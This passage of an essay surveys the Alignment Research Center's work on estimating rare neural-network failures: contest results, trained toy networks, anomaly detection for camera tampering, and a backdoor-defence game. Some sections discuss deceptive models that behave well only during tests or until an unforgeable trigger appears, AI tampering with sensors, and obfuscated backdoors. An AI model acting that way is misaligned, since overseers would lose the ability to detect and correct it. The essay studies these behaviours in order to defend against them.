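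A fixed set of points, like a pseudorandom generator, lacks the guarantee that truly random draws provide, because someone who knows the points can build a network on which they are misleading. This isn't a problem for random networks, because they aren't built with those points in mind.

The distinction is less clear than ARC's rule suggests. The outputs of a wide random network at different inputs are related, unlike the Liouville values, which the mechanistic estimator treated as unrelated. Researchers can calculate how closely the outputs are related from the distribution of the weights, without running the network. Someone who started from that calculation and then checked an evenly spread set of inputs might get nearly the plain average of the outputs. They could justify this estimate either by assuming that outputs at unchecked inputs resemble those at checked ones, or by deducing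 the resemblance for networks of this kind. If so, "mechanistic" describes the argument behind an estimate more than the program that produces it, so the rule would be hard to enforce in a contest.

ARC had hoped for a criterion that did not use the word "mechanistic". With N runs, sampling has a squared error proportional to 1/N, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports a conjecture that some mechanistic estimator always improves on sampling by enough to make this total finite, which takes only a logarithmic speedup. ARC could then have searched for any estimator with a finite total, a purely mathematical property, and hoped that the ones it found would be mechanistic.

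They found such estimators for several problems, including random logic puzzles. Then an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related version of the conjecture, which makes the conjecture itself very likely false. The researchers checked the counterexample in Lean. The proposed test also passes methods it should exclude, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods often achieve the same improvement and, as Hilton and colleagues put it, "are not mechanistic". They regard this as only a small setback for the matching sampling principle, which requires estimators to match sampling but not to beat it. However, the principle still depends on the word "mechanistic", which remains undefined. They estimate that the work took about a person-year, and say it was a mistake to put so much effort into a problem AI was likely to solve soon.

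### Wider and shallower networks

For Phase 2, the organizers changed the networks to a width of 1,024 and a depth of 16. The budget grew about eightfold, so it was again enough for about 65,000 runs. AIcrowd said the purpose was to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Phase 2 therefore tested whether analysis would beat sampling where the theory predicted it should, rather than providing a neutral comparison of the two.

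*Everything we tried*, by the contestant 504aldo, fully describes an entry that was in about tenth place in September. 504aldo reports that analytic methods scored about 200 times better than pure sampling on these networks. In units of 10⁻⁸, where lower is better, sampling scored about 120 and the entry scored 0.54.

| Version of the entry | Share of budget | Squared error (× 10⁻⁸) |
|---|---|---|
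| Averages and covariances only (ARC's example) | 2% | 393 |
| With third-order cumulants | 50% | 4.5 |
| With an approximation to fourth-order cumulants | 49% | 2.3 |
| The same method after further refinements | 25% | 2.1 |

Nearly all the accuracy came from the third-order cumulants. ARC's published third-order algorithm would have used 3.7 times the budget, so 504aldo needed a way to track them with less computation. Each layer adds its own departure from the bell curve, which every later layer transforms. Dropping the contributions of all but the four most recent layers raised the squared error to about 100 × 10⁻⁸, nearly as high as the error from sampling with the whole budget. 504aldo succeeded by compressing the older contributions gradually.

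The fourth-order approximation is harder to classify. 504aldo noticed that one table of fourth-order terms was close to a multiple of the table of covariances, with a different multiplier for each layer. The entry uses multipliers fitted on eight of the contest's public networks, and this roughly halved the error without extra computation. 504aldo doesn't know why the relationship holds. When another contestant looked for it in a different set of fourth-order terms, it was almost exact after the first layer but had nearly vanished by the last. 504aldo replied that they had measured different objects.

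The entry never runs a network on sampled inputs, yet in this step it generalizes from the behavior of eight networks to that of new ones. This resembles the forager's inference from a sample of berries and is reasonable for the same reason, since the organizers draw every network independently from one known distribution. But it isn't the kind of reasoning the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was looking for. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) express less interest in methods that rely heavily on sampling or on "fine-tuned constants". ARC also set aside a separate prize for ideas, awarded at its discretion, so a numerical ranking evidently didn't capture everything it wanted.

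### How the result depends on width and depth

The conjectured error bound, (L/n)^K, helps explain why the two phases went so differently. The ratio of depth to width, L/n, was 1/8 in Phase 1 and 1/64 in Phase 2. For third-order cumulants, the bound is therefore 512 times smaller in Phase 2, if the constant stays the same.

A contestant measured the change in more detail. The forum thread *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE* gives the squared error of an analytic method divided by that of a matched sampling method, for networks of many shapes. Values below 1 mean the analytic method did better. The figures are medians because a few networks had very large errors under both methods.

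| Depth | Width 64 | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.07 | 0.78 |

At the Phase 1 shape, 256 by 32, the two methods were about equally accurate. At the Phase 2 shape, the analytic method's error was about an eighth of sampling's. This is a much smaller advantage than 504aldo's, so the result also depends heavily on the particular estimator. A claim that an estimator beats sampling therefore means little unless it specifies the width, the depth and the distribution of the weights, which have the same role as the hypothesis class in PAC learning. An estimator that is excellent on wide, shallow networks can be more complicated and less accurate than sampling on narrow, deep ones.

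The contest also showed that an estimator can clearly fail the criterion. At depth 32, the cumulant entry failed to match plain sampling, scoring 99.7 against sampling's 64.7 (lower is better), however sensible its reasoning was. Checking an estimator for coherence alone can't reveal that it is far from the truth.

That failure doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which is only the claim that some mechanistic estimator succeeds. A better estimator may exist for deep networks, and ARC is confident that its methods can improve. Wu and colleagues list two cases that remain open even for random weights: networks whose depth grows without limit, and networks of fixed width when the required error shrinks towards zero. In the second case, the width can't grow to make an estimator's approximations more accurate.

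## What a guarantee of accurate estimates would leave out

A proof of the matching sampling principle for random networks of every width and depth wouldn't cover trained networks, which are the ones people use. Even an accurate estimate for a trained network would leave open whether it will keep receiving the same kinds of inputs, why it gives the outputs it does, and which outputs count as failures.

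### Trained networks

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks, with between 8 and 1,408 weights, meant as test cases for understanding a network completely. ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and give the position of the second-largest. At each step, the network combines the new number with a few stored values, using the same weights every time. The estimator has to work out how often the network is right when the numbers come from a bell curve.

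The smallest of these networks that ARC analysed takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has 10 weights. Its answer depends on whether a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ is positive, where a₀ and a₁ take different values in different regions of the plane. In most regions the answer is right regardless of the exact values of a₀ and a₁. In two regions a₀ and a₁ should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network is wrong only when x₀ and x₁ are nearly equal. ARC used the tiny angle between the network's boundary and the correct one to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as accurately.

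| Numbers in the list | Weights | Accuracy | ARC's estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 99.99% | far more efficient |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | about as efficient |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | no adequate estimate |

Checking every region soon becomes impractical, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the network with 32 weights, ARC saved work by treating regions that were nearly mirror images as the same. For the network with 432, it looked for neurons with recognisable functions and found some that compute the largest number so far with one number left out. This is useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99 percent of the time.

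But most of the trained network's other neurons are too densely connected to analyse in this way, and the errors from treating small weights as zero add up. Knowing what some of the parts do is therefore not enough to calculate how often the whole network fails. ARC would consider matching sampling on this network "a major research breakthrough".

ARC regards this analysis by hand as a warm-up for an automatic method. In 2025, it reported progress on networks that have one very wide hidden layer and whose training changes only the last layer's weights. Cumulant propagation may fail on these networks because it drops the high-order cumulants, which training can make the largest. ARC's alternative takes as advice the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network. ARC believes an algorithm could learn these coefficients during training. ARC could add up the resulting terms by brute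 force when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but was still looking for an efficient method for other cases.

### Weights that hide their structure

Even if good advice exists, it may be impossible to extract from a finished network. *Indistinguishability obfuscation* is a way of rewriting a program without changing its outputs. If two programs of the same size behave identically, no fast algorithm can tell which one was rewritten. Winer of ARC notes that most cryptographers believe such rewriting is possible, and that if it is, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case.

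This doesn't refute the main version of the matching sampling principle, which requires only that good advice exists. The advice could contain the program from before the rewriting. But someone who has only the rewritten weights may have no feasible way to find it.

This is one reason why the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to build the advice during training. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains why this might work, using a model that behaves catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a certain logical formula. Suppose the formula has 400 clauses, each of which rules out one input in eight. If the clauses are random, the fraction of inputs that satisfy such a formula is on average (7/8)^400, or about 6 × 10^−24. If training selected the formula because many inputs satisfy it, that estimate could be far too low, and we may be unable to discover this from the formula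 alone. But the training process had the information it used to select the formula, so an algorithm running alongside it could record that information with a similar amount of computation.

This argument gives good reason to think the information exists at some point, but weaker reason to think an algorithm can turn it into usable advice, which remains ARC's riskier assumption. The guarantee would also cover only networks whose developers watched the training, which excludes weights downloaded from a stranger.

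### Facts about the world

When the input distribution is unknown, ARC proposes to learn it from samples and then analyse the network mechanistically. In the simplest case, described by Winer of ARC, the inputs follow a normal distribution with a known spread and an unknown mean.

Suppose a network fails on berries wider than 11 millimetres. Berry diameters follow a bell curve with a true average of 8 millimetres and a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, so the failure rate is 0.135 percent. If the forager runs the network on 10,000 berries and counts failures, the typical error is 27 percent of that rate. If the forager instead uses the same berries to estimate the average diameter and calculates the failure rate from the bell curve, the typical error is about 3 percent of the rate.

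The improvement depends on the bell curve being the right shape. If one berry in 200 belongs to a giant variety 12 millimetres across, the true failure rate is about 0.63 percent. The calculation still gives about 0.14 percent, whereas counting failures would reveal the problem. The assumed family of distributions has much the same role as the forager's hypothesis class, and analysing the network cannot justify that assumption. ARC has more flexible families in mind, such as the outputs of a generative network, but Winer says ARC has spent very little time on them.

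David Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* (2025) argues that ARC's plan is most likely to fail at separating facts about the world from facts about the network, which Matolcsi didn't know how to do. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did. The reasons for that lie in American history, not in the network, so an explanation of the network has to take the pattern as given. But if an explanation also takes it as given that a model behaves well whenever asked, the explanation can't help detect a model that behaves well only during tests.

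A search for explanations might also waste effort on irrelevant ones. Suppose a model uses the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but never learned that gravity explains both. An algorithm that looks for the best explanation might use up its whole budget rediscovering gravity before it reaches anything relevant to deception. Matolcsi calls this the problem of capacity allocation.

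In 2026 someone who had returned to ARC, evidently Christiano, posted a long reply. ARC had once expected to accept some facts about computations as given, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. It now aims to explain everything about a computation and to accept only facts about the input distribution, preferring simple ones. That preference should exclude "This model always behaves nicely", which takes about as many parameters to express as the model itself, while "Obama follows Barack" takes very few. Capacity allocation also matters less, because the advice doesn't have to cover unstructured details, which the estimator handles by using more computation.

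The reply makes ARC's plan clearer and easier to test, but also more ambitious, as ARC acknowledges. As with Occam's razor, which facts count as simple depends on the language used to express them. ARC has not yet tested whether a preference for simple facts separates the two kinds of fact in a real network.

In *Low Probability Estimation*, the third post in the series, Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. If each property appears in 2 of every 10,000 prompts and the three are independent, they occur together in 8 prompts per trillion. If they always occur together, the figure is 25 million times as high. The correct answer depends on how people write prompts, and the network may contain no information about that. ARC holds that an estimator needs to capture only as much about the world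 as the model does. Matolcsi accepts this as a standard for catching a scheming model but doubts that it would help to predict ordinary misbehaviour.

A scheming model could also wait for a signal that testers can't produce. Christiano's example is a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody had factored. Any distribution that testers construct will give those factors a negligible probability, so even a perfect estimate of the risk would be negligible, and training the model to reduce it would change nothing. ARC says it will need to handle distributions that nobody can feasibly sample from, but Matolcsi knew of no way to do this.

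### One particular network

An estimator that is accurate on average over many networks may still be inaccurate on the one in use. A single accurate estimate is also weak evidence, since it may be close by chance. ARC therefore suggests testing an estimator on many slightly altered copies of a trained network, made by adding noise to the weights, or preferably on networks retrained from different random seeds. These networks resemble the one in use far more than random networks do, so success on them is better evidence. The network in use could still be an exception, and its owner can't find out by sampling if the failures are rare.

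The problem is worse when networks are selected for low estimated risk. Suppose an estimator greatly understates the risk for one network in 10,000. Someone who picks a network at random is unlikely to get one of these. But a million networks would include about a hundred of them, and a search for the lowest estimated risk favours them. ARC intends to train models to lower their estimated risk, which is a search of this kind.

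ARC's "train and explain" version addresses this in principle. It fixes the estimator before the training algorithm is chosen, so suitable advice must exist even if the training algorithm searches for low estimates. The 2026 reply to Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* adds that a question singled out by an n-bit description may need about n more bits of advice. Picking the worst of a million cases would therefore take about 20 extra bits, which are easy to store but still have to be found.

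### The right output for the wrong reason

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts very well what the vault's cameras will show. An estimator might correctly calculate that they will show the diamond 99.99 percent of the time. This doesn't reveal how often the diamond will be there and how often someone will have tampered with the cameras. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of extracting information that a model has but doesn't report, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* points out why this matters: someone who uses such a model to choose actions may choose ones whose results only look good.

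PAC learning has a similar gap, since a rule that predicts edibility from thorns can be as accurate on the hillside as one based on whatever makes berries edible.

ARC's proposed solution is *mechanistic anomaly detection*. Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, the second post in the series, describes the original idea roughly as follows.

1. Collect many cases in which the cameras show the diamond and nobody could have tampered with them.
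2. Find an explanation of why the AI guarding the vault produces this result. In these cases, the explanation will depend on the diamond staying where it is.
3. In each new case, check whether the same explanation accounts for what the cameras show, and raise an alarm if it doesn't.

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* called finding specific enough explanations the main technical risk. Matolcsi also doubts the last step. Suppose a robber attacks with a swarm of tiny robots, which never appeared in the original cases, and the AI defeats them with a swarm of its own. The diamond is safe, but it is unclear whether this is for the usual reason. In contrast, an AI that has always done whatever would eventually bring it power could betray its owners for the same reason it used to behave well.

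Explanations that appeal to goals raise a further difficulty. People explain the food on a shop's shelves by saying that the staff are competent and that stocking shelves is their job. One could similarly explain the camera pictures by saying that a competent AI aims to produce them, but this explanation fits honest protection and tampering equally well.

ARC's most developed response relies on tampering being fragile. The test is to remove half of an AI's actions and check whether the cameras still agree. If the AI was honestly guarding the diamond, the robber may get it, but the cameras will still agree. If the AI was tampering with the cameras, one may show the diamond and another an empty vault. Matolcsi describes a case where this test fails. If the robber is also tampering and an honest AI is defending the cameras, removing half of the AI's actions leaves some cameras undefended, so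 they disagree and the test wrongly classifies the honest AI as tampering. ARC had no solution for this case.

ARC's work on rare failures avoids some of these problems. ARC says that estimating their probability has "relatively objective success criteria", because the target is a well-defined number, whereas "diamond" is an informal concept. ARC also hopes to use such estimates against tampering. Even a skilled tamperer might get caught once in a trillion attempts. A developer who could estimate that probability and train the model to reduce it might therefore discourage tampering without having any examples of it.

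Winer of ARC wrote in 2026 that "nobody has managed to turn" the hope behind anomaly detection "into a mathematically well-defined conjecture". Some colleagues remain optimistic, but the work is mostly on hold. Outside ARC, awestover's *MAD Agenda* proposes some mathematical conjectures as a way to make progress. A standard for reasons is therefore at an earlier stage than the matching sampling principle, whose numerical conditions researchers can already test.

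### Defining a catastrophe

To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, someone first has to supply a program that recognises one. ARC's default idea is to use a weaker AI that people trust, with advantages over the stronger AI whose actions it checks. The weaker AI could take much longer over each proposed action, question the stronger AI, run experiments and flag anything it doesn't understand.

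If this detector has even a small chance of recognising each catastrophic action, a deceptive model will have a higher estimated risk than an honest one. But a much more capable model might find catastrophic actions that the detector will never recognise, and then even a perfect estimate would be no use. False alarms are also a problem. Suppose an honest model triggers the detector by mistake in one case in a million, and a deceptive model does the same but also takes a catastrophic action that the detector catches in one case in a billion. The deceptive model's estimated risk is then only 0.1% higher than the honest model's.

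ARC thought it was more likely to fail at estimating probabilities than at finding a useful definition of catastrophe, so it gave the definition less attention. In 2025 it planned to repair an imperfect detector by also counting an output as bad if it looked harmless for an unusual reason. That repair depends on anomaly detection, which lacks a definition of a reason, so the definition of catastrophe has the same gap.

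Winer thinks the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the question of what to align an AI to. He finds the most plausible answer to be that an AI should help users according to their present preferences and defer to their future judgment on hard questions. But the AI could then do well by influencing that judgment instead of improving anything, and a developer would have to tell the two apart.

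Matolcsi was more worried that estimation would fail even with a good detector. Suppose someone gives ChatGPT ten random English words. How likely is it to write at least a hundred words that end with a threat to kill the user? Matolcsi thought a reliable estimate was clearly impossible because so many unlikely routes lead to such an ending. ARC answered that estimates need not be precise and only have to reflect what the model "knows". After more than a year at ARC, Matolcsi still couldn't explain what this meant. Matolcsi also recalls, in *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, being unable to tell outsiders what kind of object a heuristic argument is.

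The experiments on random networks have since shown that an estimator can measure some very rare events from the weights alone. They don't answer the question about ChatGPT, whose weights are far from random. The 2026 reply gives a clearer account of explanations, in which a good explanation of a trained network would let an estimator answer typical questions about that network as well as it answers questions about random ones.

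### Judging one input at a time

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different standard, in the form of a game. This standard is closer to Valiant's and applies to single inputs. A *backdoor* is a hidden change that makes a rule give a different answer on a particular input, called the trigger.

1. An attacker who knows the defender's method chooses a distribution D and a rule f from a class.
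2. Someone draws the trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker chooses a second rule f* from the class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to decide whether to accept or reject.

A class is *ε-defendable* with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with at least that probability against every attacker. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who knew it before choosing f could build a backdoor into f and produce f* by removing it, and the defender couldn't tell which rule was the original.

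With unlimited computing time, the best possible confidence depends almost entirely on the VC dimension d of the class. It is either 1 minus a quantity proportional to dε or one half, whichever is larger, since the defender can always guess. Defence can fail if, for example, the class shatters twenty kinds of berry, all equally common. The attacker can start from a random labelling and reverse the label of one kind, which changes the labels on a twentieth of D. The result is another random labelling, so the defender can't tell that it was altered.

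When ε is much smaller than 1/d, the defender can use learning. Suppose d is 20 and ε is one in 100,000. The defender draws 20,000 random inputs, labels them with the suspect rule, and uses them to predict the label of the suspect input. The chance that f and f* agree on the whole sample is better than 80 percent, and in that case the prediction is based only on f's labels. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and rejects if most predictions disagree with the suspect rule. With enough repetitions, the defender provably wins with a probability of at least about 99.7 percent.

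The same method runs quickly if the class has a fast PAC learner, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. Some classes, such as decision trees, can also be defended in other ways. A *decision tree* takes an input through a series of yes-or-no questions to an answer, called a leaf. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves, all inputs are equally likely, and ε is 2^−50. If x* reaches a leaf after a questions in f and b questions in f*, the two trees disagree on at least 2^−(a+b) of all inputs. So a + b is at least 50, and at least one of a and b is 25 or more. A random input has at most about a 1 in 34,000 chance of needing that many questions in the original tree. The defender can therefore reject any input that needs 25 or more questions. Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it runs the tree only once and learns nothing from other inputs.

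Christiano and colleagues proved that polynomial-size circuits, which can carry out any computation of modest length, are not efficiently defendable if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The attacker starts with a function that uses a secret key to produce answers that look random, and obfuscates it. After learning x*, the attacker makes a *punctured* key, which gives the same answers everywhere except at x*. To anyone who has only the punctured key, the original answer at x* looks like a coin toss. The attacker then adds the wrong answer for x* and obfuscates the result.

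If the attacker had added the right answer instead, the program would behave exactly like the original, so obfuscation would make the two indistinguishable. Nobody who has only the punctured key can quickly tell the right answer from the wrong one, so no fast defender can do noticeably better than guessing. The obstacle is computation time rather than VC dimension, because the attack changes one input out of 2^n and a defender with unlimited time would nearly always win. The defender has enough information but no fast way to use it, like a learner facing the decryption rules that Kearns and Valiant studied.

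A defender may instead have to judge a whole network without being given a suspect input. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers triggers that are fixed patches, such as a few pixels, that force one answer whatever the rest of the input is. Deciding whether a ReLU network has such a trigger is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class of problems that computer scientists believe is harder than NP. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) studies how hard it is to reconstruct a trigger when the defender has example inputs labelled by whether they contain it. An attacker can make such examples rare, so a defender may not be able to obtain them.

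Christiano and colleagues intended the game as an analogy for a model that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere. The original rule f corresponds to a fully cooperative model, and x* to an input on which the deceptive model misbehaves. The defender only has to detect a departure from f, so the game can be stated without defining "mechanistic", a reason or a catastrophe. But a real model's triggers would come from its training, not from a random draw, so the theorems don't transfer directly. A defence based on learning is also less reassuring when a similar learning process may have produced the deception.

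Unlike the defender in the game, real developers can observe how training produced the model. In the attack on circuits, a defender who had the original key could calculate the right answer for x* and detect the backdoor immediately. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest studying versions of the game in which the defender receives information about how the attacker built the function.
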